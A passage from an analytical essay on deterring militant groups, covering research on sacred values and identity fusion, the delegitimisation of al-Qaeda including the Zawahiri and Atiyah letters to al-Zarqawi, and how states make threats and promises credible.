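But in all six experiments, participants would have had to give up something sacred to comply. When a shrine is threatened, believers can keep it by complying. A person who would never sell Jerusalem might, out of the same devotion, call off an attack to save Mecca. The backfire effect is therefore a strong reason not to demand something sacred, but a much weaker reason not to threaten it.

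A believer may see attacking as a religious duty, and would then have to choose between that duty and the sacred thing under threat. Ginges and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people could trade one sacred value for another, so believers might be able to make this choice too.

### Iranians and the nuclear programme

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, tested an explicit threat in an online survey of 1,997 Iranians, just over half of them inside Iran. They asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. About 14 percent of those asked about energy and 13 percent of those asked about weapons said Iran should not stop the programme, however great the benefits of doing so.

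In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third included a warning that the United Nations would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated how much they approved of the deal and how angry it would make Iranians.

Adding money to the deal and adding a threat produced similar answers, so Dehghani and colleagues combined those answers and compared them with answers to the basic deal. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, adding money or a threat lowered approval and raised expected anger. It had no such effect on the other participants.

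Because the results were combined, they do not show that the threat alone would have backfired. The fall in approval was also barely significant on a one-sided test. Dehghani and colleagues cite Iran's expansion of its programme as sanctions increased as further support, but governments may have increased the sanctions because the programme was growing.

Participants who held nuclear weapons sacred did not become angrier or less approving when the deal included money or sanctions. With only 75 such participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. If the difference is real, how a state words its demand may matter a great deal. Iran describes uranium enrichment as part of its energy programme, so a demand to give up enrichment may conflict with a sacred value, while a demand never to build a bomb may not.

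The people who held nuclear energy or weapons sacred tended to be more religious and closer to the regime than other participants. Even a small minority can matter if it influences the government. But 83 percent of the participants were men and about three quarters had a university degree, so the sample does not represent Iran as a whole, much less its leaders.

### Devoted actors and identity fusion

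The anthropologist Scott Atran, who worked on both studies, explains such results with the idea of "devoted actors", who defend sacred values because they think it is right, largely regardless of what they might lose or how likely they are to succeed. Their commitment is strongest when they also feel at one with a group or cause, which is called identity fusion, so that an attack on it feels like an attack on themselves.

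Sheikh, Gómez and Atran (2016), in *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model*, interviewed 260 people in two Moroccan neighbourhoods with past links to militant jihad. They asked whether participants would go to jail, use violence, let their children suffer physical punishment or die for the full imposition of sharia, or Islamic law. To measure fusion, they asked participants to choose between drawings of two circles, one representing themselves and the other representing friends they thought of as brothers and sisters. They counted people who chose complete overlap as fused.

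In Sidi Moumen, a part of Casablanca, only fused people who held sharia sacred were, as a group, more willing than unwilling to make such sacrifices. In Jemaa Mezuak, in Tetuan, most participants agreed so strongly with the statements that it was hard to compare groups.

In the second part of the study, an online experiment with 644 Spaniards, some participants wrote about how followers of Islamic State and al-Qaeda interpret sharia, a task meant to make them feel that democracy was under threat. The others wrote about a neutral topic. After the threatening task, fused people who held democracy sacred were the most willing to make sacrifices for it. After the neutral task, neither fusion nor sacredness made a difference, and hardly anyone wanted to sacrifice anything.

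The threatened devoted actors also rated Spaniards as physically stronger and jihadis as weaker than other participants did. People who underestimate an enemy may also underestimate the harm it can do, so threatening something sacred could make its most committed defenders take the threat less seriously.

Threats may affect less committed people too. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, surveyed 1,200 Palestinians about control of the airspace and borders of a future state. People who did not hold this control sacred ranked it higher after a reminder that Israel opposed it, while those who did hold it sacred hardly changed their ranking. This evidence is weak because each experimental group included only about 40 people who did not hold it sacred, and these people also tended to rank it higher after reading about a different issue, the refugees'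 right of return.

### The dispute over what drives extreme sacrifice

In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) question whether sacred values matter as much as fusion. They ran six studies with Americans and Spaniards on gun rights and abortion. Participants rated how non-negotiable their position was, how strongly it rested on moral conviction and how fused they were with it, and then said whether they would fight or die for it.

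When Martel and colleagues considered fusion, sacred values and moral conviction together, fusion was consistently the strongest predictor of willingness to sacrifice. In the first study, with 291 Americans, sacred values also helped to predict it but moral conviction did not, and the gap between fusion and sacred values was only marginally significant. Across the six studies, fusion and sacred values did not reinforce each other as the devoted-actor theory predicts.

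The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Sheikh and colleagues measured fusion with close friends, while Martel and colleagues measured fusion with a position on an issue. Someone who agrees with "I am one with my position on gun control" may be likely to agree with statements about fighting for it, partly because the questions are similar. Few people who answer an online survey about gun control also expect that they will ever have to die for their position.

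An analyst choosing what to threaten still needs to know whether sacredness or fusion matters most. If it is sacredness, the analyst needs to study the shrine itself. If it is fusion, people may care about the shrine mainly as a symbol of their group, and an insult to the group might provoke them just as much. On either account, the most committed people are the most likely to fight when they feel threatened.

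The review *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) goes further and describes devoted actors as "impervious to deterrence". Atran argues that punishing violence is unlikely to stop them, since suicide bombers will sacrifice their own lives and even their families. But the number of suicide attackers fell briefly after Israel's punitive house demolitions, which is a reason to doubt this argument.

Atran's main historical examples are Britain and the Soviet Union, which fought on against Germany in 1940 and 1941 despite terrible prospects. Both cases are good evidence that the will to fight matters. But as Atran points out, Hitler promised the Soviets only enslavement or annihilation, so their resistance is weak evidence about threats that come with a believable promise of restraint. Khomeini, by contrast, accepted a ceasefire in a holy war when doing so let him keep his state.

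Atran's argument is also mostly about material costs, not about threats to the sacred thing itself.

### Could a threat to a shrine work?

None of these experiments gave people the chance to save a holy place by calling off an attack. The Spaniards could not make democracy safer by complying with a demand. Most of the studies tested offers rather than threats, and all of them measured what people said, not what they did.

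One question in the Palestinian research came closer to a choice between a holy place and a fight. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran asked 555 Palestinians aged 11 to 19 whether, in an imagined Israeli invasion, they would seriously consider making the pilgrimage to Mecca instead of staying to resist. Among those who treated all three main issues in the conflict as sacred, 75 percent said no, compared with 61 percent of the others. Giving up a visit to Mecca in order to resist is very different from putting resistance ahead of Mecca's survival.

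There is more evidence about what people do after someone damages a shrine. In February 2006 bombers destroyed the golden dome of the al-Askari mosque in Samarra, Iraq, which is sacred to Shia Muslims. Shia militias took revenge on Sunnis, and a sectarian conflict that had already begun grew much worse. Destroying a shrine ends the leverage gained by threatening it and gives its defenders a strong reason for revenge.

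A threat to a shrine could still deter a group that values the shrine more than attacking, controls everyone who might trigger the retaliation, and believes both the threat and the promise to spare the shrine if no one attacks. Tancredo's threat would probably not meet the last two conditions. No group controls everyone who might attack in the name of Islam, and the United States would struggle to convince anyone that it would bomb Mecca. If people did believe the threat, it would frighten and anger hundreds of millions of Muslims who had no intention of attacking anyone.

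### The legal bar

The 1954 Hague Convention forbids attacks on important cultural property, including religious monuments, unless military necessity makes them unavoidable. It has no such exception for reprisals. Tancredo and Trump both proposed destroying sites in response to an attack, without any military need, which the convention prohibits. The United States ratified the convention in 2009, after Tancredo's remarks but before Trump's. UNESCO pointed out in 2020 that Iran had ratified it too, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Amid Trump Iran threat, UNESCO reminds world that US signed treaty*.

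The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to deliberately attack religious buildings or historic monuments that are not military objectives. In 2016 the court sentenced Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi to nine years in prison for helping to destroy mausoleums in Timbuktu, Mali. The United States, Iran and Saudi Arabia are not members, so the court would have difficulty trying an American for an attack on Persepolis or Mecca. Such an attack would still be illegal under other rules of war, and a threat to carry it out is harder to believe because soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order.

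A site can lose protection if an army uses it for military purposes. The opposing army may then lawfully attack it for a military reason, within strict limits, but never because the enemy holds it sacred.

### Symbolic concessions

States can also use sacred values to make a promise more attractive rather than a threat more frightening. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised "for our tragedy in 1948", the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once the group recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Neither the apology nor the recognition would require giving up land or money.

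Such a gesture could help deterrence by making restraint more honourable. A movement's leaders might find it easier to give up an attack if they could tell their followers that the enemy had acknowledged a wrong. Unlike money, an apology also can't be used to buy weapons.

But a state could not easily withdraw an apology to punish an attack, because doing so would look insincere and might cause new outrage. Access to a holy place is easier to make conditional. A state could promise that pilgrims may visit a shrine as long as there are no attacks, but closing it because of one attacker would punish innocent worshippers and probably win the group sympathy.

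Symbolic concessions are also harder to make than outsiders may think. Recognising the right of return would offend many Israelis for the same reason it would please many Palestinians, and Hamas would anger some of its own supporters by recognising Israel. In the 2007 experiments, the concessions made absolutists less hostile to the deals, which falls well short of accepting them. The participants also never had to see their own leaders make such a concession in return.

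## Threatening reputation, moral standing and legacy

Leaders need an honourable reason to give their followers when they call off an attack. They need one even more when they carry one out, because they have to explain why their cause permits the killing. If followers stop accepting that explanation, the leaders lose recruits, money and respect.

### How delegitimisation is supposed to work

Wilner's 2011 article *Deterring the Undeterrable* proposed delegitimisation, or undermining a group's case for violence, as a form of deterrence. Long and Wilner applied it to al-Qaeda in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida* (2014). In their account, delegitimisation targets terrorists' beliefs, whereas punishment and denial target what they value or want.

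Their argument has four steps.

1. Identify how the group justifies a particular kind of violence. Islamic law generally treats suicide as a sin, for example, so al-Qaeda has to show that a suicide bomber is a martyr.
2. Find authorities whom the group's audience trusts, such as clerics, veterans of the movement or relatives of its members.
3. Spread their criticism where it exposes a contradiction between the group's principles and its actions, preferably in the group's own religious language.
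4. Let this raise the cost of an attack. Sympathisers may leave the group, and a would-be bomber may expect shame or damnation. Leaders who foresee this have a reason to hold back.

Wilner reports that in April 2007 two usually hardline Saudi religious scholars condemned suicide attacks and warned that God would make people who killed themselves suffer. Even a recruit who was ready to die would, if he believed them, expect to be punished for an act he had thought would take him to paradise.

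*Crushed in the Shadows* (Brahimi, 2010) argues that al-Qaeda's killing of Muslims contradicts bin Laden's own arguments. Bin Laden accepted that Islam normally protects civilians, but gave three reasons for killing Western ones: they vote for and pay taxes to governments that kill Muslims, Muslims may repay the United States in kind, and the real targets of 11 September were symbols of American power. The first two reasons do not apply when al-Qaeda's affiliates kill Iraqis or Saudis, and the third is hard to believe when the bomb is in a crowded market. Bin Laden also presented al-Qaeda as the defender of Muslims everywhere, so every Muslim victim weakened his case. *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda* (Kamolnick, 2012) similarly uses Islamic law to argue against al-Qaeda's terrorism.

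### When it is a threat and when it is persuasion

Much of this is persuasion rather than deterrence. A cleric who convinces a recruit that suicide bombing is a sin has changed what the recruit wants to do. A recruit who is deterred still wants to attack but holds back to avoid a penalty.

Wilner reviews the disagreement over how to classify delegitimisation in a chapter of *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, edited by Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart. Some scholars classify it as denial, because it takes away a group's support, and others as punishment, because it imposes social penalties. John Sawyer more usefully distinguishes attacks on a group's ideology or leaders from criticism of a particular practice, such as killing Muslims. Such attacks shrink the group's pool of recruits whatever it does next, so Sawyer does not count them as deterrence. Criticising a practice gives the group a reason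 to change it.

Suppose that condemnation by clerics would set a group's cause back 3 percentage points, and that bombing a market would advance it 2. The group does better by not bombing if the clerics condemn only groups that bomb markets, but if they condemn it whatever it does, bombing still gains it 2 points. A government that wants to deter market bombings therefore needs critics who will condemn a group less if it stops. Sin makes the related point that a government should first decide whether it wants to stop one tactic or make the group give up terrorism altogether.

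Few critics can make such an offer. A cleric who promised to keep quiet in return for restraint would lose the trust that made the criticism effective. Public anger, unlike a cleric's convictions, depends on what the group does. People who tolerate attacks on soldiers may turn against a group that bombs a wedding. A state can increase this anger by publicising the victims, but it cannot stop it. In such cases the state is mostly warning the group that other people will punish it.

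Wilner admits that there is very little empirical work on delegitimisation. The chapter lists three examples, and only the study of al-Qaeda he wrote with Long examines a militant group's behaviour as a whole.

### The letters to al-Zarqawi

Al-Qaeda's leaders feared for their reputation, and the best evidence is their letters to al-Zarqawi in Iraq. In an intercepted letter dated July 2005, al-Zawahiri urged him to stop attacking Shia Muslims and to stop "slaughtering" hostages on video. He warned al-Zarqawi not to be deceived by the praise of some zealous young men who were calling him "the shaykh of the slaughterers". He wrote that the movement would be "crushed in the shadows" without popular support.

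Al-Qaeda in Iraq called al-Zawahiri's letter to al-Zarqawi a fake. Hudson Institute's *The Zawahiri Letter and the Strategy of al-Qaeda* concluded that the text alone could not prove it genuine, although nothing in it showed that it was a forgery. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Letter from al-Zawahiri to al-Zarqawi* (2005) expressed the "highest confidence" in its authenticity. It is less certain that al-Zarqawi received it. Garamone's *Al Qaeda Leader's Letter Questions Zarqawi Tactics* (2005) reported that American forces had intercepted it before it reached him, but Arab News' *Zawahiri's Letter Reveals Concerns Over Executions* described this as unclear. He may not have read it until the Americans published it in October 2005.

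On 9 November 2005 al-Zarqawi's bombers struck three hotels in Amman, Jordan, and killed about 60 people, most of them Muslims and many of them wedding guests. Jordanians marched against him, and dozens of his relatives disowned him in newspaper advertisements. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Jordanians expressing confidence in bin Laden fell from about 60 percent in 2005 to 24 percent in 2006.

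A second letter, from bin Laden's Libyan aide Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, evidently did reach al-Zarqawi. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Letter Exposes New Leader in Al-Qa`ida High Command* (2006) reports that it was among the documents from the safe house where an American air strike killed him in June 2006. Atiyah confirmed that al-Zawahiri's letter was genuine and said it expressed the views of the whole leadership. He told al-Zarqawi to "keep your reputation and that of the mujahidin pure", not to kill respected Sunni clerics or tribal leaders, and to consult bin Laden before making war on the Shia or attacking neighbouring countries.

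Atiyah had seen a movement ignore such advice in Algeria, where he was in 1994 and 1995. He remembered the jihadists there as being close to taking power. But they alienated the population with their severity, and he thought they had defeated themselves.

Neither al-Zawahiri nor Atiyah objected to killing captives or enemies as such. Al-Zawahiri pointed out that "we can kill the captives by bullet". Atiyah advised al-Zarqawi to smile at people even while cursing them in his heart, and to overlook their faults until the movement had "total power and control". A group that followed this advice would kill fewer people, but it would be deterred only temporarily.

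### What al-Qaeda in Iraq did next

Al-Zarqawi did not follow the advice. In January 2006 his group joined several smaller ones in a council led by an Iraqi, which may have been a response to criticism of his prominence. A month later the al-Askari shrine in Samarra was bombed, and American and Iraqi officials blamed his group. Days before his death he released a long recording denouncing the Shia.

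*Extreme Makeover, Jihadist Edition* (Gartenstein-Ross and Barr, 2015) describes how al-Qaeda in Iraq turned Sunnis against it by repressing the people it claimed to protect. In August 2006 an American intelligence assessment still described the group as the dominant organisation in Anbar, a mostly Sunni province. But Sunni tribes there rebelled and sided with the Americans, and the revolt spread to other provinces. Together with extra American troops and a change in American tactics, the revolt largely broke the organisation.

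Al-Zawahiri and Atiyah had been right about the danger, but they did not choose the targets in Iraq. A threat to al-Qaeda's reputation would have frightened the leaders in Pakistan, who could barely get a message to al-Zarqawi, much less control him. Al-Zarqawi may also have expected to gain more from a sectarian war than he would lose in popularity. For a while he did, because Shia reprisals drove frightened Sunnis towards his group.

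### Repairing an image without changing much

The experience made al-Qaeda's leaders even more anxious. In May 2010 bin Laden wrote to Atiyah that indiscriminate violence had cost the movement the sympathy of Muslims, and proposed a "new phase" to win back their trust. In January 2011 the media adviser Adam Gadahn recommended cutting ties with the Iraqi branch, apparently without success. One official suggested changing al-Qaeda's name. In September 2013 al-Zawahiri published guidelines telling affiliates to avoid attacks that might kill Muslim civilians.

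Gartenstein-Ross and Barr think al-Qaeda's leaders cared more about keeping atrocities off camera than about preventing them. In December 2013 fighters from the group's Yemeni branch attacked a defence ministry compound in Sanaa and killed medics and other civilians in its hospital. The branch claimed the attack immediately, but apologised and promised compensation to the victims' families only after state television broadcast footage of the killings. In June 2015 al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate took three days to apologise for killing at least 20 members of the Druze minority. Critical Threats (2018) found that affiliates also avoided admitting their links to al-Qaeda, partly so as not to alienate local Sunnis.

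An analyst judging whether a group's restraint is real should look for things it gave up to its own disadvantage, preferably when outsiders were unlikely to find out. The Yemeni branch's rule over the port of Mukalla comes closer to this than its apologies do. After seizing the city in April 2015, it flew no jihadist flags, governed through a council with a local name and denied that it would ban music. But gentle rule also made the city easier to hold, and it did not last. In January 2016, residents reported that the group had stoned a woman to death for adultery.

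Concern for reputation can even encourage violence. Wilner repeats an account from the memoir of George Tenet, a former CIA director, in which al-Zawahiri called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway in 2003, reportedly because he thought it was not inspiring enough to follow 11 September. His concern stopped that attack, but a leader who calls off a small attack for fear of looking weak may be waiting for a bigger one.

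### How condemnation can help the group

When a government condemns a militant, it also tells people that he matters. Few people outside the region had heard of al-Zarqawi until February 2003, when the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, named him repeatedly at the United Nations Security Council while arguing for war with Iraq. Atiyah's letter suggests that this kind of attention was valuable to al-Zarqawi. Before criticising him, Atiyah praised him at length for defying the United States and breaking its prestige.

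Punishment can also improve a militant's reputation. Egypt hanged the Islamist writer Sayyid Qutb in 1966, and his books later inspired a generation of jihadists, including al-Zawahiri. Qutb reportedly refused to ask for mercy because he thought his words would be stronger if the government killed him. Iranian state media called Khamenei a martyr as soon as he died. For someone who expects to be remembered as a martyr, execution offers a better legacy than a long, obscure prison sentence.

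Some groups care only about a small audience. Al-Zawahiri wanted the approval of Muslims in general, but al-Zarqawi could recruit from the young men who admired his videos. Islamic State, which grew out of al-Zarqawi's organisation, cared even less about wider approval. In September 2014 more than 120 Muslim scholars signed an open letter rejecting its religious claims, but tens of thousands of foreigners joined it anyway. A movement that needs to recruit only one person in many thousands can survive the contempt of the rest, though governing them will be harder.

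Criticism may also lead a group to improve its justification instead of its behaviour. After 11 September, Islamist scholars faulted bin Laden for not warning the Americans, not inviting them to convert and not obtaining proper religious authority to kill so many people. In 2002 bin Laden published a letter inviting Americans to convert. In 2003 a sympathetic Saudi cleric, Nasir al-Fahd, ruled that Muslims could use weapons of mass destruction against the United States. If the letter and the ruling were responses to these critics, the criticism helped al-Qaeda prepare its case for a worse attack.

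### Criticism from trusted insiders

Advocates of delegitimisation can reply that most of these failures involve the wrong critic. Followers can dismiss an American official as an enemy and a state-employed cleric as a paid spokesman, but they find it harder to dismiss someone who helped build the movement.

Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, known as Dr Fadl, led Egyptian Islamic Jihad before al-Zawahiri did, and al-Qaeda used one of his books to teach recruits. In November 2007 newspapers in Egypt and Kuwait began to serialise a new book he had written in an Egyptian prison. He still believed in holy war, but now set strict conditions on it and forbade killing people because of their nationality. He argued that a visa is a promise of safety, so the hijackers of 11 September had betrayed a country that had let them in. He also thought the attack had harmed Muslims, and asked what good it did to destroy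 one of an enemy's buildings if the enemy then destroyed one of your countries.

Al-Zawahiri took Dr Fadl's book seriously. He first joked about whether Egyptian prison cells now had fax machines, implying that the jailers had dictated it, but in March 2008 he published a reply of about 200 pages. He would hardly have written so much about a critic whom nobody believed. The reply is evidence that he was worried, but no public record shows that al-Qaeda called off an attack because of Dr Fadl, whose imprisonment gave followers an easy reason to ignore him.

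Another Egyptian movement, the Islamic Group, did give up violence. Its jailed leaders called for a ceasefire in July 1997. That November some of its gunmen killed 58 tourists and four Egyptians at Luxor, which disgusted the Egyptian public and damaged the tourist trade that many families depended on. By March 1999 the leaders outside prison had accepted the ceasefire, and the jailed leaders later wrote a series of books explaining why their violence had been wrong. The leaders' authority probably made it easier for members to stop fighting without feeling like traitors. However, the government had already imprisoned thousands of members and later freed many who accepted the new position, so fear and bargaining could also explain much of the change.

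Insiders sometimes have no effect. The Jordanian cleric Abu Muhammad al-Maqdisi had been al-Zarqawi's mentor in prison, and publicly criticised his methods in 2004 and 2005. Al-Zarqawi rejected the criticism. A decade later Islamic State captured a Jordanian pilot, and Jordan asked al-Maqdisi to negotiate for his life. The group kept him negotiating after it had burned the pilot to death. Al-Maqdisi got a hearing because he had once been a teacher of the movement, but he had no power over people who thought they had outgrown him.

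### Disowning, burial and the fear of being forgotten

A militant may care about his own legacy as well as the movement's reputation. Wilner suggests that people considering a suicide attack might hesitate if families and friends called earlier bombers cowards instead of heroes. This seems plausible for someone who has not yet committed himself. Condemnation did not deter bin Laden. Saudi Arabia took away his citizenship in 1994 and his brother Bakr denounced him on the family's behalf, but he declared war on the United States two years later.

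American forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan on 2 May 2011 and buried him at sea within a day. Officials said they had followed Islamic rites, that no country was willing to take the body in time, and that they did not want his grave to become a shrine. The head of al-Azhar, the leading centre of Sunni learning in Egypt, objected that the burial broke with Islamic tradition. The burial was not much of a deterrent, because nobody had threatened bin Laden with it beforehand. His followers might not have minded the lack of a shrine either, since strict Salafis like them disapprove of venerating graves, and jihadists linked to al-Qaeda destroyed shrines in Mali in 2012.

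Some governments more regularly threaten to keep attackers' bodies from their families. Israel often holds the bodies of Palestinian attackers, partly to prevent large funerals and partly to trade them for Israelis held in Gaza. In 2019 its Supreme Court allowed the state to hold bodies for bargaining. A Russian law passed after the Moscow theatre siege of 2002 stops families from recovering the bodies of people killed while committing terrorist acts. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia's automatic refusal to return bodies violated the families' rights. Like house demolitions, the practice hurts relatives who may have done nothing wrong, and no comparable study shows that it reduces attacks.

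In a memoir of his service in the southern Philippines, the American general John Pershing wrote that American officers had reduced suicidal attacks on Americans by publicly burying Muslim attackers with dead pigs. He gave no figures, and the attacks continued. After one of them killed a lieutenant in 1911, Pershing ordered the whole province to disarm.

Withholding an attacker's name is less cruel. After a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, refused to say his name in public. Several French news organisations had stopped publishing attackers' photographs in 2016. These policies work by denial, because they take away a reward without leaving the attacker worse off than if he had not attacked. They should have the most effect on people who attack to become famous. Dr Fadl thought his own movement included some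 of these people, and complained that attacking America had become the shortest road to fame.

Withholding attackers' names is difficult to enforce. Ephesus is said to have banned any mention of Herostratus, who burned down its temple of Artemis in 356 BC to make himself famous, but a historian recorded his name and people still know it. The evidence that withholding names would prevent attacks is also indirect. In 2015 Sherry Towers and colleagues found that mass killings in the United States made others more likely for about 13 days, which suggests imitation, but they did not test whether it mattered if the media named the killer. The Christchurch gunman streamed his attack online and posted a manifesto. Less than five months later, another gunman opened his own manifesto by praising him, and killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas.

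## Making the threat and the promise believed, and checking the result

Whatever harm a state threatens, the group has to believe that attacking will bring it and that holding back will avoid it. In Gaza in 2008, Israel gave Hamas little reason to believe that holding back would avoid harm.

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, seized Gaza from the Palestinian Authority in 2007. Israel wanted the rocket fire from Gaza to stop, but it also sealed off Gaza in the hope that Gazans would remove Hamas. Kirchofer (2017), in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, points out that stopping the rockets would not have ended the blockade. Schelling had warned that an enemy without "some tolerable recourse" would react "like a trapped lion". Hamas risked losing power if it stayed quiet while Gazans suffered, so it saw escalation as its only option, and a war began in December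 2008.

A promise of restraint is easiest to believe when keeping it suits the state that makes it. During its next two wars with Hamas, in 2012 and 2014, Israel said openly that it did not intend to topple the movement. Hamas had some reason to believe this, because Israel did not want to govern Gaza itself or have a worse group replace Hamas.

In *The Strategies of Terrorism*, Kydd and Walter recommend using outside monitors and enforcers to make promises easier to believe. Monitors can tell each side whether the other is keeping an agreement, and enforcers can punish whichever side breaks it. An agreement's terms can also limit what either side could do with more power. In 1957, for example, Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives agreed to share the presidency, so neither had to trust the other with sole control of it.

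### Deterring a group during a war to destroy it

A state that has vowed to eliminate a group seems to have nothing to promise it. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, lists this among the obstacles to deterring al-Qaeda, which knew that the United States wanted to eradicate it. Wilner, who had expressed similar doubts in 2008, later argued that a state can still gain leverage by threatening people around the group whom it has not vowed to destroy, such as financiers and hosts. It can also practise intra-war deterrence, discouraging one kind of conduct while the war continues. Sin adds that only the threat attached to the forbidden conduct counts as deterrence, not the fighting itself.

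The Gulf War of 1991 is the usual example. Before it began, US Secretary of State James Baker gave Iraq's foreign minister a letter warning against the use of chemical or biological weapons. Fisher describes the implied punishment as nuclear. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition. However, the letter also warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Saddam Hussein may have thought that the United States would use nuclear weapons to avenge a gas attack but not burning oil. He also had something to lose, because the coalition's declared aim was to free Kuwait, not to overthrow him.

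A group facing elimination has less to lose as the war goes on. In the earlier al-Qaeda example, using a nuclear weapon would have cut the organisation's chance of survival from 50 percent to 5. If the campaign has already cut that chance to 6 percent, using the weapon would lower it by only one more percentage point. Wilner's argument therefore works best early in a war, or in a war that the state does not expect to finish. A state close to victory has to rely on keeping the worst weapons out of the group's hands or on offering the survivors a way out.

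Kirchofer gives an example from the second Palestinian uprising. On 10 June 2003 Israel tried and failed to kill Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, one of Hamas's most uncompromising leaders. The Israeli general Giora Eiland recalled that al-Rantisi changed his mind "overnight" about a ceasefire. Hamas agreed to one later that month, and more than a month passed without Hamas violence. Kirchofer thinks Israel had tacitly offered to let the leaders live.

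"Overnight" is too strong, since a Hamas bomber killed 17 people on a Jerusalem bus the day after the attempt. The ceasefire still suggests that a state can get leaders it is hunting to pause their attacks. It ended that summer as both sides resumed killing.

### Naming the forbidden act

A group can avoid crossing a line only if it knows where the line is. The United States has been deliberately vague about how it would respond to attacks with weapons of mass destruction, reserving the right to use "overwhelming force" and keeping every option open. This lets a president judge each case separately. Fisher thinks it also makes the United States look irresolute, and quotes another writer who observes that bigger and more indiscriminate threats are often less believable.

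Vagueness about the punishment probably weakens a threat less than vagueness about which acts are forbidden. A group that knows a nerve gas attack is forbidden can fear several possible punishments. If it does not know which acts are forbidden, it cannot tell what it must refrain from doing to avoid punishment.

If a threat covers only a narrowly defined act, the group may switch to a similar one. Towards the end of the second uprising, Israel concentrated on stopping suicide bombings, which were much deadlier than rockets. Hamas carried out fewer bombings and announced in 2006 that it was abandoning the method, but it fired more rockets and mortars. By August 2016 Israel had taken the opposite approach and would not accept a single rocket from Gaza, even a harmless one. Such a broad threat works only if the group under threat can restrain smaller factions, and Hamas did arrest some of the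 people firing rockets.

### Choosing a messenger

The National Academies panel thought distrust could distort even a clear threat. For example, many people in Muslim countries dismissed a video of bin Laden boasting about the September 2001 attacks as a Western fabrication. The panel suggested passing messages through neutral countries, the United Nations, and states that sheltered terrorists or had once been friendly to them. It warned that states with such ties often have fragile relations with the groups and cannot fully control them.

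The most convincing messenger may be one who would also suffer if the threat were carried out. After Israel defeated its neighbours in the 1967 war, Syria's president, Nureddin al-Atassi, warned the Palestinian movement Fatah against cross-border raids. Kirchofer quotes him as saying, "You will lose and drag us all along with you in the catastrophe." Fatah could not easily dismiss this as Israeli propaganda.

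Mediators also carry messages from the group to the state, and these may be false. According to a Hamas document of 25 September 2023, described by The Jerusalem Post, mediators were working harder to calm the Gaza border, and Hamas had given them new terms for humanitarian aid. Hamas attacked Israel twelve days later. A state should therefore judge a mediator by how well the group understands the state's threat, and look elsewhere for evidence of what the group intends.

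### Threatening only what the state will do

Fisher argues that democracies will not carry out the threats that would really frighten terrorists. The United States would have to consider overthrowing governments, using nuclear weapons and killing terrorists' relatives, Fisher says. Americans care too much about justice and their country's reputation to accept all this, so terrorists can conclude that what they value most is safe. In January 2006 the French president, Jacques Chirac, said that France might answer state-sponsored terrorism with a nuclear strike. The outcry suggested how hard it would be to carry out such a threat.

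This is a good argument against threats like Tancredo's, but Fisher goes too far in concluding that terrorists cannot be deterred. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front turned against its former allies when the United States threatened to put it on a terrorist list and withhold aid, steps any democracy could take. Democracies are also less squeamish than Fisher supposed. The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader in 2026, and Iran had more reason to doubt any promise to spare the regime than to doubt the threat against it.

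Even a state willing to use its harshest punishment should not threaten it for every attack. Kirchofer cites Beccaria, the eighteenth-century writer on crime, who saw that people have no reason to avoid the worse of two crimes if both carry the same penalty. A state that threatens to destroy a group for a car bombing gives the group no extra reason to avoid using nerve gas.

### Leaving the group something to lose

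A threat to a political goal works only while the goal is within reach. In the 1990s the Palestinian Authority, created under the Oslo peace accords, jailed members of Hamas and broke up its military wing. By 1999 violence had fallen to its lowest level since the accords. Palestinian leaders told Ami Ayalon, who had headed Israel's internal security service, that they were doing this not for Israel's sake but because their people expected to get a state at the end of it. "When we no longer believe that, forget about us," they said.

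The talks stalled, and the Authority released Hamas prisoners around the start of the second uprising in 2000. Israel could still hurt the Authority, and did, but could no longer deter it by threatening to deny Palestinians a state that few of them expected to get.

A state that maintains such a threat has to monitor how the group sees its own future, because the group's hopes can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the state, such as a rival's success or an ally's change of policy.

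### When a group wants retaliation

Some groups attack because they want the state to hit back, a strategy Kydd and Walter call provocation. These groups hope the response will kill civilians and convince moderates on their own side that the government is as evil as the groups claim. For years Spain responded to attacks from the Basque separatist group ETA by repressing Basques in general, which mobilised many who disapproved of the attacks. Bin Laden boasted in 2004 that the Bush administration had been easy to provoke.

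Provocation works best against a government capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government ready to commit genocide would destroy the people the group claims to represent, while one that never harms bystanders gives the group nothing to exploit. Most democracies fall between these extremes. Their leaders are under pressure to choose air raids over informers because voters can see air raids. So the public that would forbid Fisher's harshest threats may demand retaliation just broad enough to help the group.

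Kydd and Walter advise governments to strike terrorists and their immediate backers while sparing everyone else. This takes good intelligence, and a state without it should be careful about promising to retaliate. A public vow makes the threat more believable, but it also lets a group that wants retaliation choose when to get it.

Threats to a political goal can backfire in a similar way. Kydd and Walter describe "spoilers", who attack to wreck a peace agreement. Hamas carried out attacks when Israel and the Palestinian Authority were ratifying or implementing accords. A state that threatens to abandon talks if it is attacked may deter a group that wants an agreement, but it rewards a group that wants the talks to fail. Against the second kind of group, the state could instead threaten to speed up the talks, though its voters may find this hard to accept after a bombing.

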